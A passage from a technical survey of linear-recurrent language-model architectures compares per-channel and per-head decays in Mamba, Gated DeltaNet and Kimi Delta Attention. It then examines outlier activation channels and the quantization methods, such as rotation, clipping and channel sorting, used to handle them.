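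Separate decays have a consistent but small effect on loss. With Mamba-2's formula at the largest size, they lowered the loss by 0.016, or perplexity by about 1.6%. The choice of formula matters about as much, since Mamba-2's formula with one decay per head matched GLA's with one per key channel. Removing the learned offset from Mamba-2's formula did more than four times as much harm as sharing the decays. The effect on benchmark accuracy was less consistent. At the largest size, separate decays raised the average from 50.3% to 50.9% with Mamba-2's formula but lowered it from 49.7% to 49.4% with LightNet's.

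Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison in models that also correct their memory, as the delta rule does. At 1.45 billion parameters, with decays that started at 0.99, the loss was 2.591 without decay, 2.507 with one decay per head and 2.498 with one per key channel. Adding one decay per head lowered the loss about nine times as much as then giving each key channel its own. At 410 million parameters, separate decays gave no benefit, with a loss of 2.719 compared with 2.717 for one decay per head.

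The effect may be small because the heads already provide many timescales. The largest model has 32 heads per layer. If their timescales were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 2,048 tokens, each would be about 1.28 times the one before. By Cao's measure, neighbouring heads would then overlap by 0.99, so adding timescales between them would make little difference. But trained heads may not be spaced so evenly, and average timescales don't capture when a decay that depends on the text clears information. With separate decays, for example, a head can clear one key channel at a full stop while keeping another.

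All of these tests vary the decay across key channels. The original Mamba also varies it across inner channels, which correspond to value channels in GLA. There is less evidence on whether this helps. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues found only marginal improvements from giving value channels their own decays.

### Kimi Delta Attention against Gated DeltaNet

Kimi Delta Attention differs from Gated DeltaNet mainly in giving each key channel, rather than each head, its own decay, which makes the two useful to compare. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of both on 100 billion tokens, with memories of equal size.

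| Test | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.40 | 16.81 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 11.89 | 11.68 |
| Average of nine language tasks | 52.07% | 52.28% |
| Average of six retrieval tasks | 28.09% | 28.67% |
| Third needle test, 2,000 tokens | 54.2% | 63.2% |
| Third needle test, 4,000 tokens | 60.6% | 26.2% |
| First needle test, 8,000 tokens | 97.6% | 70.6% |

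The two designs have nearly the same average scores. Each does better on some of the needle tests, in which a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. Those scores may also be noisy, since Gated DeltaNet scored higher on the third test when the text was twice as long.

The larger comparison favours separate decays more clearly. Zhang and colleagues trained two hybrid models, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active per token), on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. In one, Kimi Linear, three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the fourth uses full attention. The other used Gated DeltaNet in place of Kimi Delta Attention.

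| Test | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of long-text tests | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear won 13 of 14 short-text tests before fine-tuning and 9 of 12 after fine-tuning on instructions. It also led in all eight long-text results, which used inputs of 128,000 tokens. Some margins are only a tenth of a point, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

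Zhang and colleagues suggest why varied decays might help with long texts. The full attention layers in Kimi Linear receive no information about token order, so the recurrent layers have to supply it. Rotary position encoding, the usual method in Transformers, rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds. Separate decays similarly give each key channel its own sensitivity to distance, which a single decay per head cannot do.

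The two studies differ in model size, training data, text length and the use of full attention, so it isn't clear why one found a near tie and the other a consistent advantage. The comparison that favours Kimi Linear also came from its developers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues later trained hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters and full attention layers, but they compared Kimi Delta Attention with Mamba-2 rather than Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention's lead (61.25% to 60.14%) could therefore come from the correction rule as well as the decay.

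### Erasing and writing by channel

Decay isn't the only thing a model can control separately for each channel. Kimi Delta Attention uses one number per head for both how much old content to erase and how much new content to write. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces this number with an erase gate b for each key channel and a write gate w for each value channel. If S̄ is the memory after decay, the correction for value channel j is

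eₜ[j] = wₜ[j] · vₜ[j] − Σₘ bₜ[m] · kₜ[m] · S̄[m,j]

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested versions in which only one of the two gates varied by channel. The last column shows results from the third needle test with 2,000 tokens.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Nine language tasks | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.81 | 52.28% | 63.2% |
| Only the write gate varies | 16.55 | 52.45% | 71.4% |
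| Only the erase gate varies | 16.12 | 52.79% | 84.6% |
| Both gates vary | 15.90 | 53.11% | 89.8% |

At this size, choosing which key channels to erase helps more than choosing how fast each one fades. *Integral DeltaNet* found a similar benefit in a 340-million-parameter model, which did best on perplexity and common-sense tasks when each key channel had its own readout weight and its own rate of taking in new content.

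Another version kept the decays and both sets of gates but removed the correction, using the erase gate on the query instead. Accuracy on the same needle test fell from 89.8% to 72.1%. The correction makes key channels depend on each other, so the model's recall depends partly on combining channels, not only on controlling them separately.

### Why sharing can improve recall

Convolutional models show more directly that sharing filters across channels can help. Massaroli and colleagues developed MultiHyena, a version of Hyena in which the channels of a head share a filter, and it recalls earlier items better than ordinary Hyena does.

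To see why, consider a Hyena channel that multiplies its value v by a gate k, filters the product and multiplies the result by a second gate q:

yₜ[d] = qₜ[d] · Σₛ f[d,s] · kₜ₋ₛ[d] · vₜ₋ₛ[d]

The gates act like a query and a key, but each channel compares only one number from each. If these numbers are 1 or −1, half of all random keys match the query. MultiHyena instead multiplies every key coordinate in a head by every value coordinate, which is called an outer product. It then applies the same filter to all the products and uses the query to combine them:

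yₜ[j] = Σₛ f[s] · (Σᵢ qₜ[i] · kₜ₋ₛ[i]) · vₜ₋ₛ[j]

The expression in brackets compares the whole query with the whole key. With eight coordinates, each 1 or −1, there are 256 possible keys. An exact match scores 8, and a key with one wrong sign scores 6.

Ordinary Hyena could imitate this by copying one value coordinate into eight channels, pairing each copy with a different key coordinate and adding up the results. But those eight channels would need identical filters, and an eight-coordinate value would need 64 channels. MultiHyena gets the same 64 products from eight channels. Its advantage therefore comes from a larger memory that a query can search, made possible by sharing the filter.

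GLA also forms outer products, but because its key channels decay at different rates, a query can retrieve a value stored under a key perpendicular to it. Suppose a model stores a value under the key (1, 1)/√2, in channels with decays of 0.9 and 0.5. After five tokens, querying with the perpendicular key (1, −1)/√2 retrieves almost as much of the value as querying with the original key. This kind of interference might contribute to Kimi Delta Attention's lower scores on the longer needle tests, but the published experiments don't test that.

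StripedHyena 2, a later convolutional model, shares filters within groups of channels. This suits GPUs because one filter can be applied to 16 channels with a single matrix-matrix product, whereas 16 different filters would need 16 separate matrix-vector products.

### What current models use

Some large open-weight models have a separate decay for each channel, and others have one per head. Kimi K3 uses a per-channel design, Kimi Delta Attention, in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A comparison by Peng and colleagues shows that every RWKV version from RWKV-4 to RWKV-7 also has per-channel decays. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet have one decay per head, and Lahoti and colleagues note that large hybrid models have adopted these designs. Among 2025 models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses Mamba-2 layers and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next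 uses Gated DeltaNet.

Speed is becoming a weaker reason to share decays across channels. Kimi Linear and its Gated DeltaNet counterpart took almost the same time to process a prompt, and *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) presents optimised GPU code for both kinds of design.

### Which unit to analyse

In Mamba-2, basic Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, the recurrence can differ between heads but treats all channels within a head the same way, so a researcher looking for long memory in these models should compare heads. Channels in the same head may still differ, but only through gates and other coordinate-by-coordinate operations or through what the channels store.

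In Kimi Delta Attention, GLA and the later versions of RWKV, key channels are the natural units for studying decay. A slow key channel is a row of the memory that fades slowly and holds part of every value. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the write gates also give each value channel a different operator, but not a different decay.

The gains from separate decays are measured on the whole model. They show that a head benefits from having rows that decay at different rates, but not that any of these units has a readable meaning. The loss could be just as low if each slow channel stored parts of hundreds of unrelated concepts.

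## Where do outlier channels appear, and what happens when they are removed?

Most of the evidence on outlier channels in Mamba comes from work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Engineers look for these channels because a few extreme values can ruin the precision of all the others.

### How one large value spoils the rest

A common 8-bit method converts each activation x to a whole number q:

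q = round(x / s),  s = max|x| / 127

All channels use the same scale s, which depends on the largest absolute value among them. Multiplying q by s recovers x approximately.

If a vector contains 0.3, −0.7 and 1.2, the scale is about 0.0094, and 0.3 comes back as 0.302. Adding a fourth channel with the value 100 raises the scale to 0.79, and the three small values come back as 0, −0.79 and 1.57. A separate scale for each channel would prevent this, but it works poorly on current GPUs because a matrix multiplication sums products from all channels, and fast integer hardware can't rescale each term.

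### Which vectors contain outliers

Pierro and Abreu (2024) were the first to report outlier channels in Mamba, in *Mamba-PTQ*. They ran Mamba-130M on part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the largest absolute value in each channel of the inputs to the four matrices in each block. They counted a channel as an outlier if this value was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean.

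| Matrix | Its input | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|
| In projection | Normalised residual stream, 768 channels | Under 1%, mostly consistent across layers |
| x projection, which computes B, C and a compressed step size | Inner vector entering the scan, 1,536 channels | Under 1%, no regular pattern across layers |
| Step-size projection | Compressed step size, 48 numbers | Almost none |
| Out projection | Gated output of the scan, 1,536 channels | Under 1%, no regular pattern across layers |

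One percent corresponds to at most 7 residual-stream channels or 15 inner channels per layer.

The outliers recur at the in projection because every layer reads the same residual stream. Inner channels belong to a single layer, so inner channel 300 in layer 5 has no special connection to inner channel 300 in layer 6. Even if every layer had an outlier that did the same thing, its channel number would probably differ from layer to layer. The lack of a pattern across layers therefore doesn't show that inner outliers are unstable within a layer.

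The result for the step-size projection may partly reflect the rule used to identify outliers. Among 48 numbers, none can lie more than 6.9 standard deviations from their mean, and one can lie that far only if the other 47 are equal. If Pierro and Abreu calculated the standard deviation across the channels' largest values, this 48-channel vector could hardly have contained an outlier.

### Setting the outliers to zero

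Pierro and Abreu then set the outlier channels to zero and tested the models on six tasks, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The results below are for Mamba-130M.

| Outliers set to zero at | Average of six tasks | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 52.64% | 44.25% |
| In projection | 39.37% | 0% |
| x projection | 46.71% | 26.88% |
| Step-size projection | 51.91% | 44.25% |
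| Out projection | 50.83% | 32.45% |
| All four | 40.03% | 0% |

Removing all the outliers lowered the smaller model's average by 12.61 percentage points. Mamba-2.8B's average fell by 17.49 points, from 68.46% to 50.97%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tasks, and the smaller model lost more of its advantage over guessing (83%) than Mamba-2.8B did (56%).

The HellaSwag scores look inconsistent. Removing the step-size outliers lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.45 points, but left four of the other five scores unchanged and changed the fifth by 0.09. Pierro and Abreu may have scored the intact model by a different rule on this task. Leaving HellaSwag out hardly changes the overall drops, which become 13.2 and 17.6 points.

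Nearly all of the damage in Mamba-130M comes from zeroing outliers at the in projection. These outliers are mostly the same channels throughout the model, so zeroing them removes the same few residual-stream channels from the input to all 24 layers. The smaller drop at the x projection comes from changes to Δ, B and C, which control the memory. Zeroing a channel only at the input of that matrix leaves the content that the scan stores unchanged.

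### Small scan inputs, large scan outputs

*Quamba* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured the scan's inputs and outputs in four sizes of Mamba. The inputs were typically below 10, while the outputs included values above 100. The largest outputs were in the later layers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Mamba*, plotted the inputs to the in and out projections in the last layer of a 370-million-parameter Mamba. The values reached roughly 25 at the in projection and 600 at the out projection, compared with about 30 and 400 in Mamba-2. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller values at Mamba-2's out projection to its extra normalisation step. If Mamba-130M is similar, its largest outliers are at the out projection, where removing them made the score only 1.81 points worse, so the size of an outlier is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

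Rounding the scan's inputs greatly reduces accuracy, even though the inputs are small. With plain 8-bit rounding throughout, Mamba-2.8B's average accuracy on six tasks fell from 63.0% to 45.9%. Chiang and colleagues raised it to 48.5% by limiting extreme scan inputs, to 56.4% by rotating the outputs before rounding them, and to 62.2% by doing both.

They suggest that the scan's inputs are so sensitive to rounding because Mamba computes Δ, B and C from them, so one rounding error affects both the content and the parameters that control how the scan handles it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same group found in a later paper that Mamba-2's scan is also sensitive to rounding in its input, even though Mamba-2 doesn't compute Δ, B and C from that input.

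Errors can also build up in the memory itself. Vision Mamba reads an image as a sequence of patches. When *PTQ4VM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024) rounded only this model's memory to 8 bits, its image classification accuracy fell from 76.1% to 6.8%. Quantizing only the linear layers instead reduced accuracy to 57.8%.

The difference between Mamba and attention layers also appears inside Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid model that combines Mamba layers, attention layers and groups of specialised MLPs. Chiang and colleagues applied a standard 8-bit method that keeps outlier channels at higher precision. Applying it to everything except the Mamba layers reduced LAMBADA accuracy only from 74.0% to 73.9%. The model failed when they also applied it to the Mamba layers. When they used their own method in those layers instead, accuracy was 72.9%.

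### Do the same channels stay extreme?

In *Quamba2*, Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) sorted the scan's input channels in the last block of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 by their largest values on sample texts. The channels stayed in order of size when the model ran on another text. The same state modes in B and C were also large across tokens and texts. This stability let them rearrange the weights so that channels of similar size sit together, which doesn't change the model's output, and then give each of 16 groups its own scale.

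*LightMamba* reports, by contrast, that outliers in the input of the out projection in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 appeared in different channels for different tokens. The paper tests SmoothQuant, which divides each channel by a fixed factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. This works well only if the same channels are large for most tokens. In this case, SmoothQuant reduced the error of 4-bit rounding only from 19.5 to 18.8.

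SmoothQuant worked better in smaller models at 8 bits. In the *Q-Mamba* experiments by Chen and colleagues, rounding raised the perplexity of the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 from 14.16 to 17.14, and SmoothQuant lowered it to 15.71. In the original Mamba of the same size, rounding raised perplexity from 14.31 to 18.95, and SmoothQuant lowered it to 16.17. SmoothQuant scales each channel by a fixed factor and reversed about half of the increase in Mamba-2 and 60% in Mamba, so at least some of the variation between channels is stable.

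These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different vectors. A gate and a normalisation step lie between Mamba-2's scan and its out projection, and the gate changes with every token. The studies also measure persistence differently. Suppose three channels have the values (50, 1, 1) at one token and (1, 50, 1) at the next. Ranking the channels by their largest value across tokens would label the first two as outliers at both tokens, but only one of them is extreme at each token.

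Vision models show a similar split. Cho and colleagues found that outliers in the inputs of linear layers occur in a few specific channels, whatever the image. Position in the sequence also mattered, with the patch at position 97, for example, producing similar activations in very different images. *OuroMamba* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined the decay exp(ΔA) and the write factor ΔB in the third layer of a small Vision Mamba. The outlier channels at the start of the sequence differed from those 130 steps later. Both quantities depend on the step size, which changes from patch to patch, so this result doesn't contradict the one for linear layers. Outliers among the decays also can't be enormous, because no decay exceeds 1.

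### Why residual-stream channels become outliers

Transformers also have outliers in the residual stream, so the scan is not needed to explain them in Mamba. Mamba's architecture also gives no residual channel a special role, so something in training must make a few channels stand out. The leading explanation is the Adam optimizer.

At the first training step, Adam's rescaling leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), stochastic gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to it, at 18 degrees to the first axis, while Adam moves both by the same amount, at 45 degrees. If the axes are rotated so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0). Stochastic gradient descent makes the same move as before, but Adam now moves parallel to the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even if the model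 treats all directions alike.

The experiment by Caples and Neuhaus described earlier supports this explanation, but it used a small Transformer. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with a variant of Adam, so the same cause is plausible there, but testing this directly would require training Mamba with both algorithms. The rescaling also explains only why the coordinate axes are special, not why fewer than 1% of the channels become so large.

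Outliers could also come from the normalisation step, which multiplies each channel by a learned scale before the in projection. But outliers can form without these scales. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found outliers in a Transformer whose normalisation had no preferred axes.

### Why inner channels become outliers

Mamba's inner axes are already fixed, so the question is why some channels grow much larger than others. One possible cause is the gate, which multiplies two numbers that can both be large. Multiplying two independent Gaussian variables gives a distribution with a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for each variable. Because the gate depends on the token, it could produce the scattered outliers that *LightMamba* found.

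Transformers offer some support for this idea. Chiang and colleagues found smooth attention outputs in the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, but outliers in the inner activations of its MLP. Llama's MLP also multiplies each inner channel by a gate, while its attention layers do not. However, the *Quamba* measurements don't separate the gate's effect from the scan's. The paper leaves the gate out of its discussion for simplicity, so it's unclear whether the plotted "scan outputs" include the gate.

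Accumulation in the scan is another possible cause of outlier channels. *MambaQuant* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scan repeatedly multiplies by a fixed matrix, which enlarges channels with high values and shrinks the others. This can't be right as stated, because Mamba's decays can only shrink old content.

Adding new content at every step can still make the memory grow. If a state mode receives the same input x with the same B and Δ at every token, its memory approaches

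h = Δ · B · x / (1 − exp(−Δ · |A|))

For small step sizes, this is close to B · x / |A|. The step size Δ nearly cancels out because reducing it makes the memory last longer but also makes each input add less to it. With |A| = 1, the memory approaches about 1.0 times B · x when Δ is 0.001 and 1.05 times when Δ is 0.1. Reducing |A| has a much greater effect. With |A| = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the memory approaches 100 times B · x. Mamba's values of |A| start between 1 and 16, so slow accumulation would create large outliers mainly in channels where training has made |A| much smaller.

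With a large step size, such as Δ = 5 when |A| = 1, a single token brings the memory almost all the way to its limit of about 5 times B · x. A large step size is therefore a better explanation for sudden outliers at particular tokens than for a slow build-up.

Accumulation also depends on whether a channel's inputs keep the same sign. If two channels have the same decay, the scan builds up a larger value in one that receives 1 at every token than in one that alternates between 1 and −1, because the alternating inputs mostly cancel.

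A Mamba that sharpens low-resolution images provides some direct evidence that the scan widens the distribution of activations. *Hardware-Friendly Token-Group Activation Quantization for Low-Bit Mamba Super-Resolution* (2026) compares activations before and after the scan. In a representative layer they were more spread out afterwards, and in most layers their range also varied more from token to token. But the scan also multiplies by B and C, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation.

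The learned weights are a simpler explanation for outliers that stay in the same channels. The *Q-Mamba* analysis by Chen and colleagues considers a Mamba-2 head with a constant decay and inputs that vary equally in all directions. It shows that the variance of each memory entry is then roughly

Var(h[d,n]) ∝ ‖Wˣ[d]‖² · ‖Wᴮ[n]‖²

where Wˣ[d] and Wᴮ[n] are the weights that compute x[d] and B[n]. If the weights for one channel are three times as large, the variance of its memory is nine times as large. Outlier channels in the memory would then come from x, and outlier state modes from B. Plots of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 fit this picture. The assumptions are unrealistic, since they ignore the convolution and the activation function and rule out outliers in the block's own input. But the result shows that unequal weights alone can create outlier channels, without any difference in memory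 length.

Two other observations also suggest that the outliers come from learned weights. Xu and colleagues found outliers in the matrix that computes Mamba's gates, which could make some gates large for many different tokens. In Mamba-2, the normalisation before the out projection acts on 2,048 channels together, so no value can exceed √2048, or about 45, before the learned scales are applied. Values of about 400 therefore require some learned scales of about 9 or more.

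These causes may not apply equally to other recurrent designs. RWKV-4 averages a channel's values instead of summing them, so accumulation can't create an outlier there, though large values could still enter the average. Pierro and Abreu suggest RWKV and hybrid models as subjects for future work.

### Does the damage show that outlier channels are important?

Zeroing a channel removes both the information it carries and any constant value that the rest of the model relies on. Suppose a residual-stream channel has a value of about 20 at every token and a weight of 0.1 into some inner channel. It then adds about 2 to that inner channel at every token. If the inner channel's total was 1, zeroing the outlier changes it to −1, and the output of SiLU falls from 0.73 to −0.27. Removing the outlier disrupts later computation even though, in this example, it carries no information about the text.

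Mean ablation would leave this example unchanged, so it could separate the two explanations, but Pierro and Abreu report only zero ablation. They also give each channel's largest value, not how much the channel varies from token to token, so their data don't show whether the outliers behave like constants.

They didn't compare the outliers with random channels either. That comparison would be weak if it matched only the number of channels. If 7 channels have a size of 20 and the other 761 have a size of 1, zeroing the 7 outliers removes 79% of the vector's squared length, while zeroing 7 ordinary channels removes only 0.2%. A size-matched control like Kousar and Zia's would be better.

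Clipping is a gentler test than removal. It replaces every value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, so a large positive value stays large and positive. Chiang and colleagues clipped the scan's inputs at several levels before 8-bit rounding and measured accuracy on LAMBADA.

| Treatment of the scan's input | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized model | 41.2% | 67.5% |
| 8-bit, no clipping | 34.1% | 55.7% |
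| 8-bit, top 0.001% clipped | 40.6% | 65.5% |
| 8-bit, top 0.01% clipped | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| 8-bit, top 0.1% clipped | 36.4% | 66.5% |
| 8-bit, top 1% clipped | 10.8% | 58.9% |

Clipping the most extreme values improved accuracy, because the remaining values could be rounded more finely. The exact size of those extremes evidently matters little. Clipping 1% of the values was much more harmful, especially in the small model, so the model does depend on values that are large but not extreme. These results are for the scan's input, whereas the greatest damage in *Mamba-PTQ* came from the residual stream.

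Limiting outliers may help on long texts. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 was trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens and predicts much worse at 4,000. In the *Q-Mamba* experiments, a quantized version remained stable at 8,000. *Q-Mamba* suggests that quantization limits a few outlier channels in the memory. *Stuffed Mamba* had attributed the failure on long texts to such channels, because normalisation shrinks all the other channels when a few become very large. The quantized memory at 4,000 tokens looked much like the memory at 2,000, but *Q-Mamba* didn't test the explanation by limiting only the outlier channels.

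The ablations show that Mamba depends on its residual-stream outliers, but not whether it uses them as information about the text or as a constant that keeps its other activations in the expected range.

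## Can outlier channels be rotated away?

Extreme values make rounding inaccurate, but Mamba performs much worse without the residual-stream channels that carry them. Rotation spreads each large value over many channels before rounding, and the next weight matrix reverses the rotation. Engineers can also use rotation to test which axes a model fixes, because they can merge it into the weights on both sides only where the axes are arbitrary. Elsewhere, they have to compute the rotation while the model runs or do without it.

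### Spreading one value over four channels

Most methods use a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size. For four channels it is

H = ½ · [1, 1, 1, 1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1]

A Hadamard rotation turns the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The length is still 8, but the largest value has halved. With n channels, a single outlier shrinks by a factor of √n. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) describes this as the extreme case, in which one value dominates all the others.

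As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the next matrix W can absorb the reverse rotation:

Wx = (WHᵀ)(Hx)

Engineers compute WHᵀ once and store it in place of W.

The benefit appears when the vector also contains small values. If (8, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5) is rounded to 4 bits, using whole numbers from −7 to 7, the step between levels is 1.14, so all three small values become 0. The rotated vector is (4.3, 3.5, 4.0, 4.2), which needs a step of only 0.61. Rounding it and rotating back gives about (8.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3). The large value is slightly off, but the small ones stay nonzero, and the total squared error falls by about two thirds.

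The same matrix turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), so a Hadamard rotation can create an outlier as well as remove one.

### Where a Mamba block lets a rotation through

The cost of a rotation depends on what comes before and after the vector.

| Vector | Before and after it | Cost of rotating it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Full matrices on both sides, once the normalisation's learned scales are part of the in projection | None while the model runs |
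| Input to the out projection | Gate before, full matrix after | One rotation per token; the inverse merges into the matrix |
| Input to the scan | Convolution and SiLU before, scan after | A rotation and its inverse for every token |
| Inner channels during the convolution, SiLU, scan or gate | Each operation treats channels separately | Changes what the model computes |

The pattern follows from the earlier commutation argument. *LightMamba* uses the first two options in Mamba-2, so only the rotation before the out projection has to run for every token. Mamba-2 has a second normalisation step before that projection, whose learned scales could also be merged into the next matrix. *LightMamba* keeps them separate because merging them increased the rounding error.

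Rotating the channels at every token can add little computation, because a fast algorithm computes a Hadamard rotation of n channels in about n log n additions. Xu and colleagues report that their version adds 0.91% to the computation of Mamba-2.8B.

Rotating the scan's input is more awkward. Chiang and colleagues adapted QuaRot, a rotation method for Transformers, to rotate the scan's input, round it and rotate it back, so the scan still runs on the original axes. With 8-bit weights and activations, Mamba-2.8B averaged 62.4% on six tasks, compared with 63.1% before quantization. But the extra rotations required rearranging the data in memory, and the quantized model took 10.46 milliseconds to generate each token on an A5000 GPU, compared with 9.86 milliseconds for the unquantized model.

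Quamba rotates only the scan's output and clips its input. It took 8.12 milliseconds per token and averaged 62.2%. At all four model sizes, rotating the output alone helped more than clipping the input alone.

### Equal peaks, unequal variances

Xu and colleagues found that plain Hadamard rotations can leave some channels varying much more than others. Suppose two channels are always equal. Rotating their values (a, a) by a two-channel Hadamard matrix gives (1.41a, 0), so the first channel now has all the variance.

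In general, the variance of rotated channel l is

Var[l] = Σⱼ (hₗ · kⱼ)² λⱼ

where hₗ is the l-th Hadamard direction, the kⱼ are the directions along which the data vary independently, and λⱼ is the variance along kⱼ. A fixed Hadamard matrix has no reason to weight these directions equally.

Their method, MambaQuant, first rotates the data onto the directions kⱼ (a Karhunen–Loève transform) and then applies the Hadamard matrix. Every weight in the sum becomes 1/m for m channels, so all channels have the same variance. The variances are exactly equal only on the sample data used to calculate the directions. The combined rotation can be merged into the model's weights, and Xu and colleagues use it for the connections between blocks and for the matrices that compute the step size.

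Before the out projection, where the rotation has to run for every token, they even out the channels by rescaling them first. The scale factors s have to pass through the gate, but SiLU(z/s) is not SiLU(z)/s. MambaQuant therefore divides the gate's weights by s and replaces SiLU with a version that multiplies its input by s inside the sigmoid:

(z/s) · σ(s · (z/s)) = SiLU(z)/s

Multiplying the matching weights of the out projection by s restores the original output. Rescaling keeps the axes and changes only their scale, so a small change to SiLU is enough.

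The gains were largest in vision models. In a fine-tuned Vision Mamba with 8-bit weights and activations, ordinary rounding lowered image classification accuracy from 78.3% to 32.4%. Plain Hadamard rotations, applied where they can be merged, raised it only to 33.9%, and the improved rotation raised it to 47.7%. Adding the rescaling and rotation at run time brought it to 77.8%.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In Xu and colleagues' tests, QuaRot lowered Mamba-2.8B's average on five tasks from 62.2% to 59.3% at 8 bits, while MambaQuant reached 62.1%. But in Chiang and colleagues' tests, their own adaptation of QuaRot lost only about 0.2 points on the same tasks. Unequal variances therefore don't have to lower scores much, and part of MambaQuant's lead may come from how each group adapted QuaRot. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches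 by clipping the scan's input, applying a Hadamard rotation to its output, and using MambaQuant's rotation where channels are correlated.

### Sorting channels instead of rotating them

Reordering the channels is the one change of axes that a Mamba block's channel operations allow without extra computation. Quamba2 uses this to group the scan's input channels by size and give each group its own scale. Chiang and colleagues apply the reordering to the in projection, the convolution, the normalisation and the out projection before the model runs. In Mamba-2, they first cluster the heads and then the channels within each cluster.

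The table gives average accuracy on five tasks. The QuaRot results come from Xu and colleagues, and the others from the Quamba2 paper.

| Method | Mamba-2.8B, 8-bit | Mamba-2.8B, 4-bit weights | Mamba-2 2.7B, 8-bit | Mamba-2 2.7B, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| QuaRot | 59.3% | 58.5% | – | – |
| Quamba | 61.5% | – | 57.3% | – |
| MambaQuant | 62.1% | 58.5% | – | – |
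| Quamba2 | 61.8% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 61.4% |

All the quantized models have 8-bit activations. Sorting makes the most difference in Mamba-2, where Quamba's clipping works poorly. The score of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 fell only from 70.8% to 69.4% when Quamba2 quantized its weights to 4 bits.

Quamba2 sorts channels but still rotates the input to the out projection. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the 8-billion-parameter model failed without this rotation. With the rotation and ordinary rounding of the scan's inputs, its accuracy on LAMBADA was at most 55.1%. Adding separate scales for groups of state modes and for the sorted channels raised accuracy to 68.8%, compared with 71.2% for the unquantized model.

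Rotation also helped when Chiang and colleagues rounded only the weights. A large activation magnifies the rounding error of every weight it multiplies, so spreading it across channels reduces the output error even if the activation keeps full precision.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes two hybrid models, reports that 4-bit rounding would turn 27.6% of the values entering the Mamba out projection into zeros. The models' developers note that rotation could reduce this loss, but they kept these activations at higher precision instead.

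### Why RWKV needs a different method

RWKV has fewer places where a rotation can be merged. *RWKVQuant* (2025) identifies three obstacles to merging either a rotation or a rescaling into the weights: the token shift, the sigmoid and the exponential function. The token shift is linear, although the paper calls all three non-linear. It blocks rotation because it uses a separate blending weight μ for each residual-stream channel, but a fixed rescaling would pass through it unchanged. The sigmoid and the exponential block both rotation and rescaling, since doubling their input doesn't double their output.

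According to *RWKVQuant*, applying QuaRot to RWKV-7 increases total computation by more than 99%. Multiplying by a full rotation matrix before every weight matrix would add about that much. The fast Hadamard algorithm would add much less, so the figure may overstate the problem.

*RWKVQuant* quantizes only the weights, to an average of 3.275 bits, and doesn't rotate the axes. In the roughly nine tenths of layers whose weights are evenly spread, it rounds each weight separately. In the rest, whose weights form clusters or include outliers, it replaces each group of weights with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of short vectors.

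Each token-shift weight μ[d] multiplies only channel d, so an error in it matters more if that channel has large activations. *RWKVQuant* therefore weights the errors by the squared activations when it builds the codebook for μ. In the smallest RWKV-7 this lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 24.71 to 18.41, but in the largest RWKV-6 it made no difference.

The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks. Plain rounding and QuaRot use 3.25 bits per weight.

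| Model | Unquantized | Plain rounding | QuaRot | RWKVQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 0.1B | 43.02% | 36.22% | 34.53% | 41.10% |
| RWKV-7 1.47B | 55.08% | 45.46% | 50.81% | 52.40% |
| RWKV-6 7B | 61.69% | 58.34% | 54.29% | 60.19% |
| RWKV-6 14B | 63.65% | 61.16% | 54.76% | 62.69% |

RWKVQuant's scores may look slightly better than they should, because it was calibrated on samples from the test datasets. QuaRot did worse than plain rounding in all four sizes of RWKV-6, but better in two of the three sizes of RWKV-7. It may have done worse on RWKV-6 because that model's weights are more evenly spread than Llama's, which suits evenly spaced rounding levels. Rotation would reduce this advantage, since it adds up many weights and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution, which has longer tails. None of these results concern outlier channels in RWKV's activations, because the activations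 were kept at full precision.

### Do separate decays make outliers worse?

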